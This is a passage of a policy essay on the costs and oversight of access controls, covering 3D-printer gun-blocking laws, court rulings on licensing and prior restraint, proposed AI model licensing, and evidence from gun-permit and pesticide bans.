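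Buyers lose their anonymity under Mill's register, which records their address and their reason for buying. Most won't mind, but somebody hiding from a violent former partner might, and so might somebody whose purchase reveals an illness. A doctor's certificate could be better for them, if the shop kept no copy. Which measure is milder therefore depends partly on which loss one is trying to avoid.

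A register can harm the people listed in it even when officials aren't malicious. In June 2022 the California Department of Justice accidentally published personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. Burglars could have used the list to find guns, and stalkers could have used it to find people who had armed themselves out of fear. Records that reveal more about buyers are more useful to investigators, but they also do more harm if they leak.

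**Chilled enquiry.** People may also stop looking things up if they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban. He compared the months before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Visits fell by about 20%, although nobody had banned the articles or punished anyone for reading them.

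Page counts don't show who stopped reading, but would-be terrorists are too rare to account for much of a 20% fall. If surveillance caused the fall, nearly all the lost readers were harmless, though public interest in some of the subjects may have been fading anyway. The result may not apply to a chemist's register, which gets no news coverage. It is more relevant to controls on knowledge, where a gatekeeper might record what people ask.

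**Unequal treatment.** In 1851 Parliament considered a clause that would have allowed only adult men to buy arsenic. Mill wrote to the Home Secretary to protest that it insulted all women by treating them as likely murderers, and the clause did not become law. Rules that look neutral can also have unequal effects, because somebody has to decide whom to check. Police in England and Wales can stop and search people for weapons and drugs, and for years they have searched black people at several times the rate of white people. Most searches find nothing, so much of this burden falls on people who have broken no law.

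### Making 3D printers block gun parts

Several of these burdens appear together in a current American dispute over 3D printers, which build objects in layers from a digital design. The printers can make toys, artificial limbs and spare parts, but also gun parts. Privately made guns without serial numbers, called "ghost guns", are hard for the police to trace. Federal authorities received reports of about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to a US Department of Justice report that Lieb (2026) describes in *‘It’s not going to work’*. The report doesn't include a figure for guns made with 3D printers. Police think the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare was probably killed with a 3D-printed gun in New York in 2024.

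States first restricted gun makers and designs. California already bans 3D-printing guns without a manufacturing licence and lets victims sue people who distribute the files. According to News From The States, six states passed laws on printed or unserialised guns in 2026: Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington. A proposal in Minnesota failed. New York also regulated the printers, and California followed in September. Washington's legislators had also considered such a rule, according to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers* (2026).

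Under both laws, a printer must block every job until an algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a gun or certain gun parts. Every print is therefore restricted by default, even a plastic hook. But the laws themselves are permissive by default, because the sales ban takes effect only if someone shows that the blocking is feasible.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
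| Who judges feasibility | A working group of experts | The state's Department of Justice, after ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes a standard |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the state issues rules | One year after the Department issues rules |
| If nobody shows that blocking is feasible | No ban until the working group decides that it is | No ban, and if there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the Department can stop checking |
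| Exemption in the law | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, once the attorney general approves | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |

Neither ban is in force. *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives the state up to 90 days to convene its experts, the experts a year to report, and officials nine months to write rules. The ban, in *Three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), would begin a year later, so buyers might not notice any change until 2029. California's date is even less certain, because ASTM had not written a standard when *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) was published. If a standard appeared in mid-2027 and the Department took two years to write its rules, the ban would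 begin in mid-2030.

The law's sponsor, the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, points out that many people caught printing guns couldn't legally have bought one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes its examples. Police arrested a San Jose teenager who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns, and a man on probation for domestic violence who had a printer running in a closet and 35 devices for converting guns into machine guns. A gun shop's background check can't stop someone who prints a gun instead of buying one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, says in *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) that a printed gun also has no serial number and no paper trail.

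This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer Mill's register. A list of printer owners would hardly help the police trace a particular gun, because there are so many owners and nothing on the gun connects it to one of them. Some states require people to put serial numbers on printed guns, but a criminal can ignore the requirement. So if blocking works, these milder measures are not good substitutes for it.

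Evidence on whether the problem is growing is mixed. Everytown reports that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, but that percentage doesn't show how many guns were recovered. California's figures, in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026), show that the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell by 17% in 2025 and by 37% from 2021. Both could be true if printed guns are replacing guns built from kits. The fall might also mean that the state's earlier laws were working before it passed this one.

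The main objection is that blocking won't work. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing thinks so in *'It's not going to work'*, although his association supports the laws. He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), Schneier accepts the goal but compares the method to copy protection on films and music, which also tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. A company that sells shape-recognition software replies that the technology is mature and ready to use, though the company would presumably profit from the requirement.

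Recognising a known design is probably easier than working out what an object is for, because its shape doesn't reveal that. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that a harmless pipe can look like a gun part, and an S-shaped wall hook like a part that makes a rifle fire automatically. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a model hand drill. If the algorithm lets the drill through, people can design guns to look like drills, and if it doesn't, nobody can print the drill.

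Suppose people in one state print 10 million objects a year, of which 1,000 are gun parts. An algorithm that catches 90% of the gun parts and blocks 0.1% of everything else would stop 900 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. These figures are invented, but they show why the permitted rate of false positives matters. The June draft of California's bill would have required limits on both missed gun parts and wrongly blocked objects. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), leaves the performance standards to the Department and doesn't mention false positives.

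A blocked wall hook is a small loss, but the EFF points out that people also use 3D printers for everyday repairs and life-saving medical equipment. If the printer sends each file to a remote computer for checking, someone else may see an unpublished invention or a private work of art. Mir (2026), in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, calls New York's rule a mandate for "surveillance and censorship". Running the check inside the printer could avoid the surveillance, but the printer would then need regular updates to recognise new designs. The makers of those updates would need gun files for testing, so New York's law lets officials build a library of gun blueprints. The law also requires safeguards for the library, because a leak would spread the files that the state wants to suppress.

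The exemptions are uneven too. The June draft would have exempted printers sold exclusively to aerospace, biomedical and engineering companies, but the final law exempts only prop-makers by name and lets the Department add others. New York's exemption for gunsmiths doesn't cover hospitals or schools. The California Senate's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* lists shared workshops, privacy groups and small manufacturers among the opponents, as well as the National Rifle Association.

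How much safety people would get in return depends mostly on who is printing the guns. Decker estimates that the world already has more than three million 3D printers, and owners in California may keep theirs. A skilled gun-maker could use an old printer, buy one in another state or replace the software. The final California law doesn't make it a crime to disable the blocking, though the June draft did for people who intended to make guns. But a teenager with a new printer and a downloaded file might give up when the file doesn't print. Blocking is therefore likely to prevent some impulsive or unskilled attempts and few professional ones, and nobody has yet measured how many of each there are.

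By Sidgwick's standard, the two states are right to wait for proof of feasibility. His standard also calls for evidence that the ban would reduce crime, which neither law requires. A printer might detect gun parts reliably in a laboratory while the number of shootings stayed the same, because people who wanted guns got them some other way.

### The victims' liberty

Defenders of control can reply that this way of counting leaves out the people control protects. Someone killed in a shooting loses every liberty, and people who live with the threat of violence lose smaller ones. Surveillance can deter people from reading, but fear can deter them from much more, such as walking home at night or letting their children outside. A permissive default also harms people who usually had no say in the matter, while the buyer at least gets what he wanted.

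This reply is correct, and Mill and Sidgwick could both accept it, because both thought protecting people from one another was a proper reason to restrict liberty. So the inconvenience to honest buyers can't settle the matter, since few people would think a hobbyist's right to print a hook without delay was worth a life.

But a control burdens honest buyers even if it protects nobody, as would happen if would-be killers just used older printers. The reply could also be used to defend bad controls as well as good ones, because, as Mill warned, almost any freedom could help some criminal. As the break-even rule implies, even a modest chance that a control would work might justify a heavy burden on researchers if the material could start a pandemic. A heavy burden on millions of owners of a tool that helps one person kill another needs much better evidence that it would save lives.

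## Who checks the gatekeeper?

Even when a control is worth its burdens, the official who runs it has different interests from the public. In the invented example behind the break-even rule, the average applicant has a one in a million chance of carrying out a successful attack. If that attack would do $31 million of harm, approving the applicant costs the public about $31 in expected harm, while the applicant gains $500. The official gains nothing from approving. If the applicant carries out an attack, people will ask who approved the application, but hardly anyone hears about the harmless people who were refused. The official's safest course is therefore to refuse, or never to answer.

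Officials can also use their discretion to do favours or punish opponents. In November 2022 a jury in Santa Clara County, California, found the sheriff, Laurie Smith, guilty of misconduct that included favouring VIPs for permits to carry concealed guns and leaving ordinary applications unprocessed. In 1963 civil rights marchers in Birmingham, Alabama, needed permission from city commissioners, who could refuse it for reasons as vague as "morals or convenience". One commissioner, Bull Connor, told a member of the movement that the marchers would get no permit and threatened them with jail. Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister, marched anyway and was convicted. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1969, ruling that officials who license speech need "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

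### Leave to publish

In 1643 the English Parliament ordered printers to get a licenser's approval before publishing a book. John Milton attacked the order a year later in *Areopagitica*. He argued that judging books well takes learning, but that learned people would not want to spend their days reading bad manuscripts, so the job would go to people who were ignorant, overbearing, lazy or corrupt. He suspected that booksellers with monopolies had helped bring about the order. He also compared it to shutting a park gate to keep the crows in, and thought it would fail.

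Milton's point about who takes the job applies to any office that checks routine applications all day. It is weaker where the cases are few and interesting, as they may be for a committee that reviews experiments on dangerous viruses. Milton would have kept a rule requiring printers to register their names, so that the authorities could act against a harmful book after it was published. He would not have extended tolerance to Catholicism, and in 1651 he became the licenser of a government newsbook himself.

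The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in his *Commentaries* in 1769 that freedom of the press in law consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", though the state may still punish authors for what they have published. He argued that licensing would let the licenser's prejudices settle every disputed question in learning, religion and government. He borrowed a comparison with poisons, which a man may keep in his closet but may not sell as medicine. Lawyers now call a legal ban imposed before publication a *prior restraint*.

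Blackstone's rule does little to protect writers if the punishment after publication is severe. It also allows action only after publication, which is too late for something like instructions for making a pathogen.

### The burden on the censor

American courts have allowed some licensing of expression. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reviewed a state law requiring exhibitors to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore theatre owner, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. Maryland admitted that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction because the licensing procedure was defective, and held that people may challenge such a scheme even if they never applied for a licence.

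The Court accepted that a state could require exhibitors to submit films in advance, but only with safeguards. The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before the court decides must be as brief as possible, and the court must decide promptly. Access is still restricted by default while the censor and the court are deciding, because the exhibitor has to wait. But because the censor has the burden of proof, the film can be shown if the evidence is inconclusive.

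Delay could make a censor's mistake permanent, because one theatre rarely earned enough from one film to pay for a long lawsuit, and a distributor could show the film in another state instead. In the only reported Maryland case that gave the timing, the first court decision took four months and the final decision took six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. This suggests that many exhibitors who gave up had good cases too, although it doesn't show how often the board was wrong overall, since exhibitors presumably appealed only when they expected to win.

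Three years later the Supreme Court found that an Illinois ordinance was too slow because it allowed censors 50 to 57 days before they went to court. However, in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that these procedures are unnecessary for permits unrelated to what people want to say, such as those for large gatherings in a park. Officials who issue those permits still need adequate standards.

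### Guns and the special need

New York used to license people to carry concealed handguns only if they could show "proper cause", which meant a need for self-defence greater than the general public's. The Supreme Court struck down this requirement in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022). The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that when the Second Amendment's text covers what someone wants to do, the government has the burden of proving that a restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms.

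In footnote nine of *Bruen*, quoted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the Court left shall-issue gun licensing in place in 43 states. It accepted conditions meant to check that applicants are law-abiding, and contrasted them with rules that require an official to form an opinion. It repeated its wording from Shuttlesworth's case about narrow and definite standards. It also left open challenges to shall-issue schemes in which long waits or exorbitant fees keep ordinary people from carrying guns.

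Most later disputes are about how much this footnote protects. The Supreme Court of Illinois relied on it in 2025 to uphold the state's permits without any historical inquiry, even though police there may object to applicants they reasonably suspect of being dangerous. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *People v. Thompson* (2026), argues that the footnote is probably not binding, because *Bruen* was not about shall-issue licences. It adds that such licences date only from the 1960s, later than may-issue ones, so they might fail a strict historical test. It would be odd to strike down the fairer system because it is newer, but the test considers only tradition.

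Other courts have also mostly allowed fixed conditions. New York adopted many new rules after *Bruen*. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, let the state require that applicants have good moral character, but not that they disclose their social media accounts. Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Gun Licensing Training Requirement Can Move Forward* (2025) reports that the same court found an 18-hour training course likely constitutional. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 5/18* (2026) lists a petition asking the Supreme Court whether footnote nine relieves the state of having to justify such a course.

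In Hawaii, permits to acquire guns expire and owners must bring some guns in for inspection. A panel of Ninth Circuit judges struck down both rules in *Yukutake v. Lopez* (2025). The court vacated that decision four months later so that more judges could rehear the case. *Ninth Circuit Court Just Upheld of These Ridiculous Gun Laws* (Charles, 2026) reports that the court upheld the rules in September 2026.

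Hawaii had already lost a case that was only about a default rule. Its law barred people from carrying guns into shops and other private property open to the public unless the owner had expressly agreed. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck this down in *Wolford v. Lopez*, by six votes to three. Owners can allow or ban guns under either default, so the dispute was about what happens when they say nothing. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS issues another Second Amendment decision invalidating Hawaii’s restriction* (2026), the Court thought that someone running errands would have to ask at every business and risk prosecution each time.

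Fixed conditions don't help applicants if nobody reads their applications. In September 2025 the Justice Department sued the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, its first lawsuit on behalf of gun owners. According to the complaint, as Fox News reported, the sheriff's department received 3,982 new applications in about 15 months. By 8 May 2025 it had approved two and refused two, while 1,210 applicants had withdrawn and about 2,768 were waiting. According to the complaint's figures, which LAist also reported, applicants waited an average of 281 days before anyone began processing their applications.

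The sheriff's department disputed these statistics, according to WTOP's *Justice Department lawsuit alleges Los Angeles sheriff processes concealed carry licenses* (2025). It settled the lawsuit in August 2026 and agreed to speed up licensing. Police1's *DOJ settles suit with LASD over alleged 'unconscionable delays'* (2026) reports that by then the Justice Department considered the sheriff's department to be meeting its legal deadlines. If the original figures were right, only two applicants received a refusal they could appeal. Some of the 1,210 who withdrew may have moved or changed their minds, but many probably gave up after hearing nothing.

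### The bomb article and the encryption program

Publishing dangerous knowledge is harder to reverse than showing a film. In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Lawyers have since treated his words as the test for blocking publication on national security grounds.

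Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, found that the government had met this test in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents, but the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Warren issued a temporary restraining order and then, on 26 March, a preliminary injunction. He didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would be worse than wrongly infringing the magazine's rights.

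The injunction was still in force and under appeal in September when a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then abandoned the case, and the appeals court dismissed it without deciding whether the injunction was lawful. *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No higher court has ruled on Warren's reasoning, so the case is weak authority for either side. It is better evidence that a gatekeeper achieves little by silencing one publisher if others can work out the same secret.

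The litigation over encryption code also ended without a final answer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. US regulations classed encryption software as a munition, so the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it where foreigners could read it. He sued in 1995. In 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form in which people write programs, is speech, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. When the government moved the controls to another department, she ruled against the new version too.

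A Ninth Circuit panel upheld Patel's decision in May 1999 by two votes to one. In September the court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the case returned to Patel, and she dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. The withdrawn opinion has no binding force, though people often cite the case as having established that code is speech. Another appeals court did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when judging a restriction on it.

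### Showing proof of age

A gatekeeper who checks a single fact has much less room for abuse. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of a site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. The six-justice majority reasoned that the state may keep such material from children, and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to enforce an age limit. The majority treated the burden on adults as incidental, so it required only that the law advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

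Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues dissented. They would have made Texas show that no less restrictive measure would work as well, because adults have a right to see this material and many will not want to identify themselves first. Texas forbids the websites to keep identifying information, which may reassure visitors who trust the websites to obey. The decision makes it only slightly easier to defend identity checks in other settings, because it concerned material that the state could forbid to some visitors entirely, and because a visitor's age is far easier to establish than their intentions.

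### How the tests might apply to AI

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the lawyer Alex Mark and the AI researcher Aaron Scher examine how these precedents might affect controls on advanced AI. They consider a licensing scheme that requires companies to demonstrate that a model is safe before release, and a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act for classifying AI research. They think both are sound policies, but expect each to face different legal problems.

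They expect courts to extend First Amendment protection to training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not to a model's weights, the numbers a computer uses to run it. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, so the comparison is weaker than they suggest. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's text output as the user's speech.

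If the First Amendment applies, licensing would need safeguards like those in *Freedman*: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. Tests of a model's text, such as whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon, might also have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think such tests could meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack.

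But the scheme would then contain two conflicting burdens of proof. The company has to show that its model is safe, and the government has to justify any refusal. If the evidence about a new model is inconclusive, the first rule keeps it off the market and the second allows its release. Congress could try to avoid the conflict by letting the government refuse a model solely because a test result is missing or inadequate, though a court might see this as shifting the burden back to the company.

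Classifying research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher believe the government could stop a scientist from publishing only if it met the "direct, immediate, and irreparable" standard, which they think would require hard evidence of danger. A judge might know less about the danger of the research than Judge Warren knew about the hydrogen bomb.

Administrative law is a separate obstacle to licensing AI models. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic or political importance, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have no longer deferred to an agency's own reading of its powers. Mark and Scher found no agency with the authority to license AI models generally. A new agency would also be slow to make rules. The White House can take 90 days to review a significant rule before public comment and another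 90 days after it, and the comment period for a complex rule can last 180 days. Mark and Scher count up to 208 days for approval to collect information from companies, although the steps they list add up to 268.

They propose that Congress exempt the agency from much of this, including public comment. That would help the agency keep up with the technology, but public comment is how outsiders discover that a rule favours the companies that helped write it. A short comment period, or one that follows an emergency rule, would preserve some of that check.

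Mark and Scher expect less difficulty from the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to provide due process and equal protection (the Fifth imposes similar duties on the federal government). There is no fundamental right to develop technology. But a company that already holds a licence may have a right to a hearing before losing it, as a driver did in *Bell v. Burson* (1971). Courts have allowed officials to act before a hearing when danger is imminent, for example by seizing diseased food. Mark and Scher recommend that licences expire, so that companies don't acquire an indefinite entitlement, and that regulators document their reasons if they refuse one developer more often than others.

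### Trusting the police

Great Britain has no constitutional right to bear arms, and it gives the police much more discretion. Under the Firearms Act 1968, the police must grant a rifle certificate if they are satisfied that the applicant is fit to have the rifle, has a good reason for wanting it, and would not endanger the public. This resembles a shall-issue licence, but each condition requires the kind of judgment that the US Supreme Court viewed with suspicion in *Bruen*. Under government guidance, self-defence is not normally a good reason.

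For shotguns, the same Act reverses the burden of proof about the applicant's purpose. The police may refuse a certificate for lack of a good reason only if they are satisfied that the applicant has none. When the evidence about purpose is inconclusive, an otherwise suitable applicant can have a shotgun but not a rifle. Anyone refused either certificate can appeal to a court that considers the merits afresh. Certificates last five years. The Act sets no deadline for deciding a new application, so the British system protects applicants least against delay.

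A gatekeeper can also fail by approving someone it should have refused. In July 2021 police in Devon returned a shotgun to Jake Davison, which they had taken from him after he assaulted two teenagers. The next month he killed five people in Plymouth, and in 2023 an inquest jury found serious failings in the force's licensing. An appeals process could not have prevented this, because only people who are refused have a reason to appeal. The American safeguards have the same gap. A gatekeeper who controls something dangerous also needs an independent auditor to re-examine a sample of approvals.

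### Rules for the gatekeeper

| Rule | What it helps prevent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Favouritism, retaliation | Attackers learn what they have to fake |
| Deadline | Silent delay | Officials rush the difficult cases |
| Written reasons | Refusals on improper grounds | Reasons may reveal secret intelligence |
| Independent appeal | Uncorrected mistakes and bias | Poor applicants may not be able to afford it |
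| Expiry | Approvals that outlast the facts | Each renewal is another chance to stall |

A deadline is useful only if something happens when an official misses it. Automatic approval would be reckless for a deadly pathogen, since an attacker might get access by applying during a backlog. Treating silence as a refusal is safer, provided the applicant can appeal. Similarly, under English planning law, if a council hasn't decided an ordinary application within eight weeks, the applicant can generally appeal as though it had been refused.

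Written reasons and appeals are more useful when the criteria for access are specific. If a licence requires a clean record and a locked store, a rejected applicant can show a court that they have both, but it is hard to disprove an official's feeling that something is wrong. When the criteria don't cover an unusual request, a gatekeeper could let staff delay it for a few days while a second person reviews it, and require a specific written reason for any longer delay. If that reason is based on secret intelligence, a judge can examine it in private, but the applicant then has little chance to correct a mistake.

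Regular figures on waiting times, refusals and withdrawals would make silent delay easier to notice. In Los Angeles, it took a federal investigation to produce them. The figures should cover established firms and newcomers separately, since a gatekeeper captured by incumbents may apply the same criteria to both but process newcomers much more slowly.

Expiry dates work best if an official cannot take away a licence by being slow to renew it. Britain extends a gun certificate for up to eight weeks if the holder applied for renewal at least eight weeks before it was due to expire.

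## What happened where access was restricted?

A licensing office can meet its deadlines, give written reasons and hear appeals, and still prevent no harm. Researchers mostly test whether a restriction prevents harm through natural experiments, comparing a place where the rules changed with similar places that kept the old ones. Because nobody assigns the rules at random, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the change.

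### Handgun licences in Connecticut and Missouri

US federal law makes licensed gun dealers run background checks on buyers, but exempts private sellers. Some states also require handgun buyers to get a permit from the police or a sheriff first, whoever the seller is. Connecticut adopted such a law in October 1995, and also required at least eight hours of safety training and raised the minimum age. Missouri had required permits since 1921 but repealed the requirement in August 2007. If licensing prevents killings, gun homicides should have fallen in Connecticut and risen in Missouri.

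*Effects of the Repeal of Missouri's Handgun Purchaser Licensing Law on Homicides* (Webster, Crifasi and Vernick, 2014) compares Missouri with the eight states around it and estimates that the repeal raised gun homicides by 22%. Other homicides hardly changed. The study had only three years of data from after the repeal, but *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History* (Hasegawa, Webster and Small, 2019) extends the comparison to 2016. Missouri's rate rose from 4.7 gun homicides per 100,000 people in 1999–2007 to 6.1 in 2008–2016, while the rate in the neighbouring states rose from 4.2 to 4.4. Missouri's rate was 24% higher than it would have been if it had also risen by only 0.2.

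But it might not have followed them. The repeal came just before a deep recession, which could have affected violent states differently from peaceful ones, and Missouri was more violent than most of its neighbours. Hasegawa and colleagues therefore compared it separately with three neighbours that had higher rates of gun homicide and five that had lower ones. The estimated increase was 27% compared with the more violent neighbours and 17% compared with the less violent ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 35% covering both. They also repeated the analysis for other states as if each had repealed a permit law on the same day. Only two of those states showed a larger increase than Missouri in the comparison with less violent neighbours, and only one in the comparison with more violent neighbours.

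The main doubt about Missouri is that at the same time it adopted a "stand your ground" law, which widened people's right to kill in self-defence. Sixteen other states adopted such laws within a few years, and only one had a larger increase than Missouri on either comparison. The self-defence law is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, though it may explain some of it.

*Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, uses a different method called synthetic control. It compares each state with a weighted average of other states that closely matched its death rates before the law changed. The paper estimates that gun homicides in Missouri were 47% higher than they would have been without the repeal. However, it also estimates that homicides without guns were 18% higher, which a handgun law can't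 easily explain. If some other cause raised all homicides by 18%, the repeal would account for an increase of about 25% in gun homicides (1.473 ÷ 1.181 = 1.247). This correction is crude, but the result agrees well with the simpler comparisons.

*Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the law reduced gun homicides by 40% over its first ten years. It found no reduction in other homicides, as one would expect if the law was responsible. The gun industry's trade association, the NSSF, attacked the study in *Weak Bloomberg Study Draws Unfounded Conclusions* (2015), accusing the researchers of choosing the years and variables that gave the result they wanted. The choice of years does seem to matter, because McCourt and colleagues followed Connecticut until 2017 and estimated a smaller, though still large,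 reduction of 28%. A more serious weakness is that the synthetic Connecticut used for comparison consisted mostly of Rhode Island, so a few unusually violent years in one small state could have exaggerated the effect.

Background checks at the point of sale did much less when no permit was required. McCourt and colleagues found no consistent effect on deaths in Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had extended background checks to private handgun sales. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (2022) and found the same pattern in other states. One likely reason is that many people ignored the laws. When Washington required checks on private sales, protesters held an "I will not comply" rally in the state capital, and many county officials in Colorado said they would not enforce a similar law. The number of background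 checks did not rise in either state, so the results there don't show whether enforced checks would work.

The evidence for permits is more consistent, but Degli Esposti and colleagues point out that all the synthetic-control studies of permits concern Connecticut or Missouri. A small group of researchers produced these studies, and one of them worked on seven of the 17 studies in the review. Two later studies included other states. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* covers all the states from 1976 to 2022 and links permit laws to an 18% lower rate of gun homicide, but reports no reduction from point-of-sale checks alone. However, in half of the states that adopted permits, homicide trends already differed somewhat from those elsewhere before adoption. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* links Maryland's adoption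 of a licence to a 32% fall in hospital admissions for gun injuries and Missouri's repeal to a 36% rise. Michigan, which abolished its licence only for purchases from dealers, had no clear change.

RAND (2026), an American research organisation, has graded studies of US gun policy for a decade. The fifth edition of its review, published in January 2026, covers 207 studies. RAND is more confident than before that permit laws may reduce homicides, but it grades the evidence for this as only "limited", according to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). It grades the evidence for dealer background checks as "moderate", and the evidence for laws that make owners keep guns away from children as "supportive", the highest grade. A low grade means that few good studies exist, not that the effect is small.

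RAND also gives its highest grade to the finding that shall-issue permits for carrying concealed guns increase homicides and violent crime. Many of the states that adopted them previously had may-issue permits, the kind the Supreme Court struck down in *Bruen*. A rule that is fairer to applicants may therefore have caused more deaths, although researchers disagree about the evidence more than the grade suggests. One analysis of 33 states found 13% to 15% more violent crime ten years after they adopted shall-issue laws, but no clear change in homicides. Critics who repeated the analysis found that violent crime fell more often than it rose.

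### Banning the deadliest pesticides

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates, at 47 per 100,000 people a year. About 80% of those who died had swallowed pesticide, which many small farmers keep at home. The government's Registrar of Pesticides banned imports of the most toxic products in stages, including two common insecticides in 1995 and a third, endosulfan, in 1998. The bans applied to everyone, so farmers did not have to prove they could be trusted and shopkeepers did not have to guess which customers were suicidal.

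According to *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, 3,772 fewer people killed themselves in 2005 than in 1995, a fall of 44%. This was possible because most self-poisoning in Asia is impulsive. Someone in a crisis swallows whatever is in the house, and whether they live depends largely on what that is. *Acute Human Lethal Toxicity of Agricultural Pesticides* (Dawson, Eddleston and colleagues, 2010) followed thousands of poisoned patients in Sri Lankan hospitals and found that the death rate ranged from almost none for some products to about 42% for the weedkiller paraquat. Banning the most lethal products can therefore save many people even if it prevents no attempts.

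Sri Lanka can't be compared with a similar country that had no bans, so something else might have caused the fall in suicides. In *The Impact of Pesticide Regulations on Suicide in Sri Lanka*, Gunnell, Fernando and colleagues (2007) found that unemployment, divorce, alcohol misuse and civil war did not follow the same pattern as suicide. Better hospital treatment probably also reduced deaths. But suicides fell again after a second round of bans. The authorities phased out paraquat and two insecticides between 2008 and 2011, and the rate of suicide by pesticide halved from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2015.

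In these later figures, suicides by methods other than pesticide rose from 9.9 to 10.1 per 100,000. Even if all of that increase came from people who would otherwise have used pesticide, it offset only about 5% of the fall in pesticide deaths. Hanging is now the most common method of suicide in Sri Lanka, mainly because pesticide deaths have fallen so far.

Other people switched to different pesticides. Two insecticides that remained legal, carbosulfan and profenofos, caused 7% of pesticide suicides among hospital patients in one rural region in 2002–08. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* reports that they caused 56% of pesticide suicides in a rural study in 2011–16. The total number of pesticide suicides was falling, so the larger share doesn't mean that the bans failed. But because people can switch products, the Registrar has to keep watching which ones kill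 people and may have to ban more of them.

The bans could also have hurt farmers. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) compared crop yields in Sri Lanka with those in nearby countries and found no drop after the main bans, nor any sudden rise in the cost of growing rice. Harvests vary so much from year to year that the study could have missed a small loss, and its lead author worked for the office that had issued the bans. But a large loss would have been hard to miss. In 2021 the government banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides almost completely. Rice harvests fell steeply, and the government dropped the policy within months. The earlier bans didn't cause a loss like that because farmers still had other products that controlled the same pests.

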